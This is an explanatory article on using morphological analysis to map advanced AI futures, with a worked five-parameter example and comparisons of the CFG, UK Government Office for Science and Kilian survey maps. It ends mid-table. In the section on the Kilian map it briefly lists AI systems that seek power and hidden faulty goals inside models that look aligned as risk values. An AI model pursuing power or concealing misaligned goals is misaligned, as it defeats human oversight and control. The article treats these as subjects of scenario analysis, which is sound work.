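# Mapping advanced AI futures as combinations of parameters

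## What does it mean to map AI futures as combinations of parameters?

Morphological analysis is a method for listing the forms a complex subject could take. An analyst breaks the subject into a few features, lists the states each feature can be in, combines those states in every possible way, and removes the inconsistent combinations. Engineers use it to compare designs, and defence planners use it to prepare for different kinds of attack. In recent years, analysts have also used it to describe where advanced AI could lead. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey built a map of this kind from a survey of experts. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built one for *Advanced AI: Possible futures* (2025), and the UK Government Office for Science used the approach for its AI scenarios for 2030.

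People who disagree about the future of AI tend to disagree about several questions at once, such as how fast the systems will improve, how many companies will build them, and whether anyone will be able to control them. A two-axis grid can cover only two of these questions, and a probability tree needs a probability at every branch. Morphological analysis can cover five or ten questions without any probabilities.

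The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, according to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015). In his *Halley lecture* (1948) at Oxford, Zwicky described its aim as a "schematic perspective over all of the possible solutions" of a large problem, and named wartime jet engines as an early success. Most of the working rules analysts now follow come from Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society, especially his *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015).

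### How the procedure works

The work starts with a question. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes a group of experts who prepared scenarios for Norway's Chief of Defence. They asked what Norway's future security challenges would be. Before going further, they had to define "Norway" (a territory, a population and a set of state institutions) and "challenge" (mostly something that comes from outside).

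Next the analyst chooses parameters, each of which is one uncertain feature of the future. The Norwegian group picked four: who acts against Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. The analyst then lists the values each parameter can take, which should cover every case without overlapping. Johansen suggests fixing the two extremes first and then filling in the middle, so the list of actors runs from a state to a single individual, with networks and businesses in between. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, also allows values that can hold at the same time, but the simple counting that follows works only when they are mutually exclusive.

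The morphological field is the table of all parameters and their values. Picking one value for every parameter gives a configuration, which describes one possible future in outline. The number of configurations is the number of values for each parameter, multiplied together. The Norwegian parameters had 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations.

Reading all 768 outlines would be tedious, and most fields are larger. Ritchey's example has seven parameters with six values each, which produce 279,936 configurations. The solution is to judge pairs of values instead of whole configurations. If two values cannot coexist, every configuration that contains both can be ruled out. There are also far fewer pairs than configurations. They can be counted by multiplying the numbers of values for each pair of parameters and adding the results. Seven parameters form 21 pairs, each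 with 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of values, so 756 judgements are enough to work through all 279,936 configurations.

In cross-consistency assessment, the group judges whether the two values in each pair can exist together. It doesn't matter which one causes the other, although people often argue about causes while deciding. Ritchey uses separate marks for pairs that fit well, pairs that are possible but on the boundary, and pairs that are impossible. He also insists that the group write down its reason for each judgement at the time, because someone will later ask why a pair was ruled out and the group will have forgotten.

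A cross in a cell is an exclusion rule, which means the analyst removes every configuration containing that combination of values. The Norwegian group was left with 12 of its 768 configurations. It then merged similar ones into six classes of scenario, such as "limited attack" and "coercive diplomacy". A scenario here is a description written from one configuration or a group of similar ones. The writer has to add most of what makes it readable, including dates, causes and the order of events, because a configuration has none of these.

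In practice, a first attempt at the assessment usually turns up values that are too vague to judge, and the group has to go back to an earlier step and redefine them. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" for this reason.

### Five parameters for advanced AI

Five parameters make a field small enough to work through by hand. Three of them need some explanation.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoff speed is separate from when AI first reaches the human level, which could happen soon and still be followed by a gradual takeoff. It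 is also separate from diffusion, the pace at which the economy puts existing AI to use. A takeoff could happen inside a few laboratories while most workplaces stayed much the same.

One reason to expect a quick takeoff is that AI systems can themselves do research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once AI's contribution to research rivals that of humans, total effort would grow much faster than it ever has. This doesn't settle how much faster technology would advance, since research also takes computing power and experiments.

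Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers now rely partly on people to judge a model's output, which stops working once people can no longer tell good output from bad. CFG therefore uses the term "scalable alignment" for a method that reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, even when the systems are too capable for humans to provide accurate feedback. The definition requires only that somebody knows such a method, not that every developer uses it, and this distinction matters when judging pairs.

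A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to what a user types. A company can keep the weights closed, running the model on computers it controls and selling access, or open them by publishing the numbers. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

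With the number of leading developers and the form of governance added, the field looks like this:

| Parameter | Values | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | slow, fast | Fast: under two years from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain |
| Leading developers | one, few, many | One: the leader's best model is a year or more ahead of any model its rivals hold. Few: two to five groups within a year of the best. Many: six or more |
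| Alignment | solved, unsolved | Solved: somebody knows a scalable method |
| Frontier weights | open, closed | Open: the weights of the strongest model in existence are public |
| Governance | none, national, international cap | The highest level at which binding limits on frontier AI are in force. A cap forbids models above an agreed limit |

The third column affects how a future is classified. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff between the same two end points as in the first row, lasting 18 months when a developer goes at full speed. That takeoff is fast if the dividing line is two years, slow if it is one year, and moderate on Bostrom's scale. The governance row counts only the highest level in force because a world with an international cap will also have national AI laws, and would otherwise fit both "national" and "international cap".

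### From 72 configurations to 48

The five parameters have 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 values, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 configurations. The parameters form ten pairs. For example, leading developers and governance contribute 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, and takeoff and alignment contribute 2 × 2 = 4. The ten pairs of parameters contribute 57 pairs of values in total.

Suppose the analyst goes through the 57 and puts a cross against three of them.

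The first pair to rule out is one developer with open weights. If the strongest model is public, the leader's rivals have it too, so the leader has no model a year ahead of theirs. Takeoff, alignment and governance can still vary within this pair, so ruling it out removes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 configurations and leaves 60.

The second combination ruled out is many developers with an international cap, on the reasoning that inspectors could watch a handful of laboratories but would lose track of many. Takeoff, alignment and weights can each still take either of two values, so this removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. None of them was excluded earlier, so 52 remain.

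The third rule excludes open weights combined with an international cap, because anyone who downloads the strongest permitted model could keep training it past the limit without the inspectors seeing. This pair appears in 12 configurations. The first rule already removed the four with one developer, and the second removed the four with many developers. Removing the remaining four, which have few developers, leaves 48 configurations.

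Takeoff and alignment play no part in any of the three rules. The result therefore fits in a small grid of the other parameters, in which each 4 stands for the four combinations of slow or fast takeoff with solved or unsolved alignment:

| Leading developers | Closed, none | Closed, national | Closed, cap | Open, none | Open, national | Open, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
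| Few | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Many | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An analyst can now fix some values and see which combinations remain. For example, if there is an international cap, the weights must be closed and there must be only one or a few leading developers. This only restates the second and third rules, so it is not a finding about international agreements. The grid adds to the rules by showing their combined effect. Together, they cut the number of futures with a cap from 24 to 8, although nobody set out to make such futures rare.

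The grid also shows what the analyst has not thought about. "None" and "national" have identical columns because no rule treats them differently. Ritchey advises merging neighbouring values that the group judges the same way throughout. That would make sense if the map were only about consistency, but a government may want the two kept apart, since it will plan differently for a world with AI laws than for one without them. It may want to keep slow and fast takeoff apart for the same reason.

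The last step is to write a scenario from a surviving configuration, such as slow takeoff, few developers, alignment unsolved, closed weights and national governance. In that scenario, three companies in two countries, each licensed by its own government, might improve their models over five years without finding a way to check work their own staff can no longer follow. The five years and the two countries are the writer's additions, and a different writer could produce a very different story from the same five parameter values.

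### How the exclusions depend on definitions

All three rules look reasonable, and each of them fails under a slightly different definition.

The first rule excludes configurations with a lone developer and open weights because it takes "open" to mean that the strongest model in existence is public. CFG instead counts powerful open-weight models as present when the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a training run) are publicly available. Under a fixed threshold like this, a developer that is a year ahead can publish an older model and keep its newest private, so one developer and open weights can coexist. Dropping the first rule restores eight of the twelve configurations it excludes, because the third rule still excludes the four with a cap. The map then has 56 configurations.

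The second rule depends on how a cap works. CFG describes an agreement that restricts development above some threshold "outside designated international companies or altogether". If the agreement reserves frontier work for a few designated companies, it rules out many leading developers almost by definition. If it only sets a ceiling, it could well increase the number of leading developers, since laggards can catch up with leaders who have had to stop. The rule would then rest only on the belief that inspectors cannot monitor many developers at once. An analyst who rejects that belief restores four configurations, for a total of 52.

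Whether open weights are compatible with a cap depends on how far below the danger point the negotiators set the limit. If they set it low enough that even a retrained copy of a permitted model would be harmless, the two would be compatible, and there would again be four configurations. Johansen recommends this sort of test, in which the analyst changes one judgement at a time and checks how the result changes.

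Checking values only in pairs can miss conflicts, because three values may be compatible two by two but not all together. Fast takeoff is compatible with many developers if published models let everyone keep up. Many developers are compatible with closed weights if progress is slow. Fast takeoff is compatible with closed weights if one company pulls ahead. But it is hard to see how slower developers could keep up if fast takeoff, many developers and closed weights all occur together. Four of the 48 configurations combine all three. CFG checked triplets as well as pairs.

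The opposite mistake is to exclude too many combinations. For example, an analyst might believe that a fast takeoff usually leaves one developer in front, and might have already ruled out one developer with open weights. Ruling out fast takeoff with open weights as well would be a mistake, because the two are connected only through the number of developers. It would also remove the futures in which a few companies go through a fast takeoff together and publish their models. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to look for a conflict between every pair of parameters, and advises them to ask each time whether the connection is direct.

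### Four grounds for removing a combination

Ritchey distinguishes formal, empirical and normative constraints. Analysts also rule out combinations that are irrelevant to the decision at hand.

A formal constraint is a logical contradiction between the meanings of two values. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, one parameter included the value "only largest cities" and another included the value that everyone in the country gets the same quality of shelter. Readers can see that these conflict without knowing anything about Sweden. Under the definitions in the table, the rule against combining one developer with open weights is also a formal constraint. Anyone who applies the same definitions will reach the same answer, whatever they believe about AI or want from the map, which is true of no other ground for ruling out a combination. But it is also the ground that analysts can use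 least. Ritchey reports that formal contradictions usually make up only a small portion of the constraints in a model.

Empirical constraints exclude pairs that the group considers impossible or highly improbable, given what it knows of the world. In Johansen's example, a table of natural hazards and ways to reduce their risk, the group crossed out the prevention of earthquakes, which he notes is not possible "yet". Some empirical judgements are much less secure. The Norwegian group ruled out a state taking military control of the whole country because it thought only Russia might have a motive, and that Russia lacked the capacity, then and for the foreseeable future. The group also thought that changing Norway's regime would require full control, so it ruled out every configuration with that goal. Those make up 192 of the 768 configurations, though other rules would have excluded some of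 them. Johansen states openly that this quarter of the field depends on an assessment of Russia's army. If the cap is a plain ceiling, the rule against many developers with an international cap also depends on an empirical belief, in this case about inspection, and better inspection technology could overturn it.

Normative constraints concern what the group finds acceptable. Ritchey splits them into practical and ethical ones. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, judged it unacceptable to supply specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it. Doing so was possible, and had caused trouble before, but they considered it bad policy. In his 2022 overview Ritchey adds that normative constraints "must be used with care and clearly designated as such". This caution is especially important for maps of the future. A fire service can decide not to buy equipment without training, but a ministry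 that considers open weights intolerable while alignment is unsolved cannot prevent that future by excluding it from the map. Crossing it out would remove eight of the 48 configurations, possibly the ones the ministry most needs to prepare for.

The last ground for leaving out a combination is that it does not matter for the decision the map is meant to inform. Ritchey leaves room for this when he describes the aim as finding which configurations are "possible, viable, practical, interesting, etc." CFG says more explicitly that it discarded combinations that were "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", and it left out at least one that it did not consider unlikely. This is reasonable, since readers have limited time and a map for biosecurity officials need not track everything that would interest an economist. But someone who later uses the map may mistake a missing combination for an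 impossible one.

The share of configurations that survive is therefore evidence of the grounds used to exclude the others. Ritchey finds that between 1 and 10 percent remain in most fields. The Norwegian figure is 1.6 percent. He also observes that far more often remain in models of long-term futures, because it is hard to be confident that something will not happen over a long period. In the AI example, 67 percent remain. If a map of AI futures shrinks from hundreds of configurations to a handful, contradiction alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, and it is worth looking for the beliefs and purposes behind the other exclusions.

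### Why a surviving configuration is possible and not probable

A configuration remains if nobody found a reason to remove it. It is therefore possible as far as the group could tell, but not necessarily likely. Johansen says a scenario belongs in a set because it might happen given certain assumptions, whatever its probability. Defence planners have good reason to work this way, because armies exist to fight wars even though wars are rare. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it.

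The share of surviving configurations with a given feature depends on the analyst's choice of rules and values, so it does not measure how likely that feature is. Weights are closed in 32 of the 48 surviving configurations, but this is no evidence that closed weights have a two-thirds chance. Similarly, half of the 48 have a fast takeoff. If the analyst split "slow" into "slow" and "moderate", there would be 72 surviving configurations and only a third would have a fast takeoff, even though nothing about AI had changed.

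Probability does enter through the empirical constraints, because "highly improbable" is among the accepted reasons for a cross. Suppose the 48 surviving configurations share all the probability, so that each has about a 2 percent chance on average. An analyst could give the pairing of many developers with an international cap a 5 percent chance and remove it as too unlikely, even though it would be more than twice as likely as the average configuration left on the map.

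## Which parameters do analysts choose?

Five parameters are enough to show how the method works, but another analyst could pick a different five, and that choice limits which futures the analysis can include. A cross-consistency assessment can only remove futures from the field. If no combination of parameter values describes a future, no later step will add it.

The main maps of advanced AI futures use between five and 14 parameters. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14, and CFG uses nine. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials developed in 2023, uses five, and the revised edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), uses six. The table groups the parameters by subject.

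| Subject | Kilian and colleagues | CFG | Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Government Office for Science, 2026 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes, and how fast | Capability and generality; takeoff; timeline; accelerants; paradigm | Economically useful agents; automated AI research | Capability | Capability |
| Who has it | Diffusion; type of developer; region | Clear front-runner; narrow US lead over China; powerful open-weight models | Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
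| Whether it is safe | Safety techniques; technical safety risk; dominant risk | Scalable alignment; guardrails against misuse | Safety | Security |
| How states and companies behave | Race dynamics; international governance; corporate governance | Escalating US–China rivalry; multilateral safety agreement | Geopolitical context | Global cooperation |
| How people use it | None | None | Level and distribution of use | Adoption; labour displacement |

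Kilian and colleagues sort their parameters into three classes. "Technological transition" contains capability, takeoff, diffusion, timeline, accelerants and paradigm. An accelerant is a development that would speed up progress, such as an algorithm that makes far better use of existing computers. The paradigm parameter covers whether today's machine learning methods can lead to advanced AI or whether a new approach is needed. "Socio-technical ecology" contains race dynamics, dominant risk and technical safety risk, and "control" contains the other five. Each parameter has three or four values. The study reports 47 values in total, but its appendix defines 46. The reported total of 15,116,544 configurations also fits 46 values, with four parameters having four values each and ten having three.

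CFG gave each parameter only two values, yes and no, which makes 512 configurations. It also wrote down what would count as a yes:

| Parameter | Counts as "yes" when |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents could make the whole of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them that way |
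| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed frontier models and biological design tools can prevent misuse that kills over a million people, does over $100 billion of damage or shifts election results by over 3 percent |
| Scalable alignment | Somebody knows a method that works even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
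| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The weights of at least one model trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations are public |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other, for example by investing over $10 billion or nationalising companies |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, are bound by rules that restrict development above some threshold |

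The Government Office for Science worked in the other direction, from narrow questions to broad ones. Its experts listed 27 uncertainties, such as market structure, compute constraints and public sentiment, and grouped them under five headings. Each heading became an axis between two extreme outcomes for 2030. The 2026 edition kept most of this but gave labour displacement its own axis, because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects their jobs.

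One argument for short lists is that a person can keep a whole configuration in mind and judge it as one picture. For this reason, a variant of the method called Field Anomaly Relaxation allows six or seven parameters at most. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) applies this variant to the ways humanity might discover extraterrestrial life. Both British lists meet the limit, CFG's is slightly over it, and a list of 14 parameters is twice as long as the variant allows.

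### How CFG cut its list to nine

CFG explains its selection in the most detail. It started with 25 candidates, although its published tables list only 22, and chose them for decision relevance, meaning that a change in the parameter would alter major decisions, for example by redirecting billions in investment or changing the priorities of safety research. Under the British test, a critical uncertainty had to be highly uncertain as well as important. The 2023 edition listed more predictable trends, such as the continued dominance of a few companies, separately as background to every scenario.

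CFG then applied a second test, causal independence. It looked for parameters that were as independent of one another as possible and came from the middle of the causal chain. This meant avoiding parameters that matter only through their effect on something else on the list, as well as those that the rest of the list largely determines.

CFG excluded ten candidate parameters as too far upstream. One was a public backlash, defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. CFG reasoned that a backlash matters because it makes a halt in scaling or a safety agreement more likely, and the agreement is already on the list. For similar reasons, it removed a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips, and security at AI companies good enough to stop criminals and other non-state actors from stealing model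 weights and research secrets. It also set aside a discontinuous takeoff, in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

CFG left out three candidate parameters because they were largely consequences of other factors. Job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. Rapid uptake by more than a billion weekly users depends on capability, competition and working guardrails. CFG thought superintelligence would probably bring about the third, a decisive strategic advantage, which it defined as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence.

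Removing factors made the field much smaller. With all 22 published candidates as yes-or-no parameters, it would have over four million configurations. But CFG still used some of the upstream causes it had removed. In one of the finished scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), progress stalls because of a shortage of training data, and CFG's notes describe an invasion of Taiwan in another. This is a reasonable use for upstream causes, since a story needs some account of how its world came about. However, each cause appears only where a writer needed it, and nobody checked how a Taiwan crisis would combine with the other futures.

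Takeoff speed reappears more prominently, in the chart that Özcan and colleagues use to introduce the five scenarios. One axis shows the speed of AI progress and the other shows the concentration of development, though they say that neither is precisely defined. Readers therefore compare the scenarios by speed, which none of the nine parameters measures.

### Are the nine parameters independent?

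Voros also asks for parameters that are as independent as possible. Complete independence would be too much to ask, because a cross-consistency assessment would then have no combinations to remove. A more realistic requirement is that knowing one parameter's value should not settle another's. CFG set itself a stricter standard by requiring causal independence.

CFG's own exclusion rules don't meet that standard. It excludes scenarios with an escalating US–China rivalry but no automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This treats one core parameter as a cause of another. It also excludes scenarios with unsolved alignment but no automated research, reasoning that AI would then be less capable and misalignment less dangerous. Here, whether one parameter matters at all depends on the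 value of another.

CFG also links parameters to one another when explaining why it included them. It writes that a large American lead could reduce the pressure towards an arms race, and that a developer far ahead of its rivals would have more time to work on alignment. It expects large-scale misuse to affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty. It thinks powerful open-weight models would make misuse much more likely and limit how far ahead any one developer can get.

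CFG gave the same kinds of reasons for leaving candidates out. It treated security at AI companies as an upstream factor and left it out because weak security mainly affects whether powerful models become public and who is in the lead. But it kept open-weight models on the list, even though by its own account they mainly affect misuse and who is in the lead. If CFG had applied the test evenly, it would have dropped both or kept both.

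Some parameters are linked by definition. If an American company is a year ahead of every competitor, it is a year ahead of every Chinese developer, so the US lead cannot be narrow. Automated research and useful agents are linked nearly as closely, because it is hard to imagine AI that triples the pace of AI research but can't reliably finish a six-step office task.

The list is still reasonable, because a map made only of causally unrelated features would leave out most of what people argue about, and the links make the combinations interesting. But the figure of 512 overstates how many different futures the list describes. The test also wasn't enough to determine which parameters to keep, so CFG must have relied heavily on its sense of what policymakers should be looking at. The choice had a drawback, since a government could start improving security at AI companies tomorrow but couldn't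 do the same about whether a clear front-runner exists.

### How the maps treat the same five questions

Only the Kilian map gives takeoff speed its own parameter. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, scenario writers typically distinguish continuous progress that outsiders can observe from sudden gains that happen too fast for outsiders to observe. This distinction concerns the shape of progress, not its duration, since smooth progress could still take only a few months. Kilian and colleagues combine shape and duration. They use roughly Bostrom's durations, but they also require a moderate takeoff to be continuous and a fast one, which takes days at most, to be discontinuous. A discontinuous takeoff that lasted three months would not fit any of their categories.

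The British lists have capability in 2030 instead. Because the date is fixed, a higher level means faster progress on average, and the Government Office for Science sorts its 2026 scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. But the level doesn't show how progress was spread over the years. Two worlds could reach the same capability in 2030, one through steady improvement and the other through a jump in 2029, and a regulator would have had years of warning in the first but months in the second. CFG's nearest equivalent is automated AI research, which is a likely cause of a fast takeoff but not a measure of its speed.

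Only the CFG map has separate parameters for the number of developers and the openness of their models. Kilian and colleagues combine the two in one parameter, diffusion. AI is widely available through open-source networks, in the hands of leading companies in several countries, or confined to a single laboratory or government programme. The British axis for 2026 runs from a few companies with closed models and high prices to many companies with open models and low prices. Neither has a clear place for a few companies that publish their best models or for dozens that all keep theirs closed, and a score of 3 on the British axis could mean either.

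Putting two features on one axis excludes combinations before anyone has judged them. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, but an axis that ties them together keeps only two. Analysts don't record a reason for this exclusion the way they do for a cross in a consistency table. Voros avoided this in a similar case by using separate parameters for what a sign of alien life consists of and whether anyone intended to send it, since both radio signals and physical objects can be deliberate or accidental.

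CFG's separate parameter for developers still captures little detail. It records only whether one developer is a year ahead, so a "no" covers two evenly matched companies as well as fifty.

Every map includes alignment, but the definitions differ. CFG defines it by the developer's goals. In 2023, the Government Office for Science described the safer end of its axis as one where models follow a widely accepted set of societal values. An AI system that faithfully serves a developer with terrible aims is aligned by CFG's definition but falls short of the Government Office for Science's. The 2026 edition moved closer to CFG by basing its axis on whether systems act as intended and stay under human control, but it put malicious use on the same axis. As a result, an AI that does what every user wants, even when the user is a criminal, has no obvious score. CFG avoids this problem by making misuse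 a separate parameter.

All of the maps cover governance between states, but they differ in how far it can go. Kilian and colleagues' values run from weak cooperation to an international regime with inspections like those for nuclear material. A separate parameter covers safety standards that companies agree among themselves. CFG requires a binding restriction on development. At the most cooperative end of the 2026 British axis, countries agree on shared standards while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. The axis does not extend to a world that limits how powerful AI may become.

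Four subjects appear on every list: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, whether it is safe, and how states deal with one another. Takeoff speed and open weights, which feature heavily in public debate, each have their own parameter in only one of the maps.

### Yes-or-no values and graded ones

A yes-or-no parameter doesn't distinguish between cases on the same side of its threshold. In the CFG map, AI that triples the pace of AI research has the same value as AI that multiplies it by a hundred, although the second would probably lead to a very different decade. A binding treaty between the United States and China alone counts as no agreement, because it has two members instead of 20.

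The meaning of a fixed threshold can also change over time. CFG put the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10^26 floating-point operations, so its threshold for powerful open-weight models, 10^27, was about twice that. It cites an estimate that runs of up to 10^29 will be feasible by 2030. If developers get that far, the threshold will be 1 percent of the largest run. A "yes" would at first mean that a model at or near the frontier is public, but by 2030 it might only mean that somebody released an old one. The scenario writers also departed from this threshold. In a storyline by Özcan and colleagues, governments ban the open publication of models above 10^26, a tenth of CFG's threshold.

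The Government Office for Science also began with only the two extremes of each axis, which gave it 32 combinations. It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to keep the numbers manageable. Five values on each of the five axes would have given 3,125 combinations. After choosing its scenarios, the office scored each one from 1 to 5 on every axis. The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario, for example, scored 3 for both capability and use, which no combination of extremes could express. Because the office added the middle values only at this stage, nobody tested whether they were consistent with one another.

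Graded scales leave more room for disagreement than CFG's definitions. The 2026 edition describes what a 1 and a 5 mean but not the scores between them, so two people could disagree over whether a given year was a 2 or a 3, with no rule to settle it. The ends of the scale also change between editions. In 2023 the low end of capability was a system limited to answering prompts under human supervision. In 2026 the Government Office for Science placed it at systems that automate many digital tasks, and stressed that even a 1 means AI substantially more capable than today's. CFG's thresholds are crude, but anyone can look up whether a model of a given size is public.

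### Overlapping values in the Kilian map

Several values in the Kilian map overlap, most clearly in the timeline for AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can. "Under 20 years" means before 2040, and "20 to 40 years" means between 2035 and 2070. A system that arrives in 2037 fits both. One that arrives in 2065 fits both "20 to 40 years" and, counting from 2022, "over 40 years".

Race dynamics has a similar problem. Its values are cooperation, isolation, monopolisation by technology companies, and an arms race between countries. The last two could happen together, with a few giant companies buying up their rivals while their governments compete for military advantage, but an analyst would have to pick one. Race dynamics also overlaps with the takeoff parameter, because the two moderate takeoffs differ mainly in whether governments and companies saw the change coming and were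 competing to bring it about.

The technical safety risk parameter has no value for "no major technical risk". Its three values are goals that nobody can align, systems that seek power, and hidden faulty goals inside models that otherwise look aligned, all of which involve a serious alignment failure. But under another parameter, dominant risk, the value "misuse" means that alignment is under control. Read literally, that contradicts every value for technical safety risk, so a strict cross-consistency assessment would have to remove all the configurations where misuse is the main danger, which are a third of the field.

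*Definitions for Conditions*, an undated sheet that defines nearly the same parameters, divides the subject in yet another way. Its takeoff speed parameter has no fast value. Instead, the sheet describes a "hard takeoff" under capability, as part of what human-level general AI would involve. It was evidently difficult to separate how capable AI becomes from how quickly it gets there.

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their parameters depend on others and that not all are mutually exclusive, which they report worried some of the experts they surveyed. They told respondents to rate each value separately and leave the connections for later. This works for a survey, but the count of 15 million configurations overstates the number of distinct futures, because some configurations describe the same world and others are impossible.

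### Facts about technology and choices about policy

All of these lists mix things that people will discover with things that people will decide. Whether a scalable alignment method is possible is a fact about technology, although funding affects how soon anyone finds one. Developers decide whether to publish their models' weights, unless a government decides first. Governments decide whether to make a multilateral agreement, and CFG's definition of one requires the EU to take part. CFG writes largely for policymakers, so EU officials who use the map will find one of the EU's own decisions listed as an uncertainty.

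Kilian and colleagues tried to put the parameters that policy can influence directly in a separate class, which they call control. But that class includes whether current safety techniques will work on much stronger systems, and a government can fund research on that question but can't choose the answer. They put race dynamics, which governments do influence, in a different class.

The British scenarios leave out any new policy by the UK government so that departments can test their own ideas against each one. They include global cooperation, on the assumption that it is mostly up to others.

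Readers of the CFG map can separate its parameters in a similar way. Suppose governments control two of them, the agreement and whether to allow powerful open weights, but not the other seven. The 512 configurations then become 128 situations, each with four possible policies. The useful comparison is between policies within the same situation, because an official who compares whole scenarios may credit a treaty with a good outcome that was due to a breakthrough in alignment.

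### What is missing from all of them

None of the lists has a parameter for how strictly individual countries regulate AI. Kilian and colleagues cover international bodies and company standards, CFG covers agreements among at least 20 countries or regions, and the British sets exclude UK policy and otherwise cover relations between states. CFG considered the 2024 US presidential election, partly because of its effect on export controls and open-weight releases, but classed it as upstream. A world with tough national laws and no treaty therefore looks the same on these lists as a world with neither, although companies would behave quite differently in the two worlds.

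Physical limits get little attention too. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) lists six constraints, including energy efficiency and the difficulty of updating physical infrastructure. These could decide whether the future holds one dominant superintelligence, several rivals, a web of interdependent AI agents or only AI below the human level. CFG treated chip supply as an upstream factor. Kilian and colleagues have no parameter for factors that slow progress, and all three values of their accelerants parameter make it faster. The British editions include constraints on computing power, but only as part of a broader axis. The Government Office for Science concedes that compute, data, energy and infrastructure may be a significant constraint in many futures.

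Analysts choose public opinion almost as rarely. CFG set aside both a backlash and the possibility that half of Americans come to see AI systems as conscious. The 2026 British edition includes public trust under adoption, and notes that trust could be one of the most important influences on how far adoption goes.

The lists also leave out the order of events. CFG's parameters record whether something has happened, and the British ones describe the state of the world in 2030. With AI, the order could matter more than the final state. A "yes" for both scalable alignment and automated AI research could mean that researchers found the alignment method two years before AI began to speed up its own development, or two years after, when something irreversible might already have happened.

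## Can expert ratings produce a map of AI futures?

Kilian and colleagues surveyed people about how likely each value was and how much it would affect security, then computed scenarios from the answers. This let them consult far more people than would fit in a workshop where experts judge pairs of values. But respondents rated each value separately, so their answers didn't show which values fit together. Most of the problems with the Kilian map come from trying to infer this from the ratings.

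### Who answered

Kilian and colleagues argue that a single group of experts suits established subjects, where expertise is plentiful, but that advanced AI is too controversial and poorly understood to rely on one. They contacted universities, technology companies and existential risk organisations that work on AI safety. They also approached published machine learning researchers and risk analysts, and recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, probably because the impact questions required more speculation and value judgements, as some respondents told them.

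These people were not a random sample of AI researchers. Someone who reads alignment forums is more likely than most to have thought about AI systems that seek power, and probably more likely to expect them. The researchers also acknowledge a strong Western bias, which matters because one of the questions is which region will develop advanced AI first.

The answers are also old. Kilian and colleagues first posted the paper on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. The recent breakthroughs they mention are PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. The scores are best read as what one part of the field believed in 2022.

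### What the scores measure

The likelihood form, *Instructions*, offered five labels running from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and two keys for turning them into percentages. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent in the first key and 0 to 10 percent in the second. A respondent who gave something a 15 percent chance would tick "very unlikely" under the first key and "unlikely" under the second.

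Before giving their ratings, respondents also had to assume that AI can reach "radically transformative abilities this century" and can improve itself, and that no catastrophe interrupts its development. They had no way to show that they doubted this. Their ratings for slow progress and low capability therefore reflect how likely they thought those outcomes were in a world where much more is achievable.

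Respondents rated each value's impact on stability and security on a scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease". Kilian and colleagues converted the answers to scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more disruptive values. An early version of the survey, *Scenario Mapping*, told respondents that if every option in a question seemed bad, they could stay neutral or pick the most and least bad. To the extent that respondents followed this advice, an impact score shows how a value compares with the others in its own question, so it is risky to compare scores from different questions.

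The main results were as follows.

| Parameter | Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
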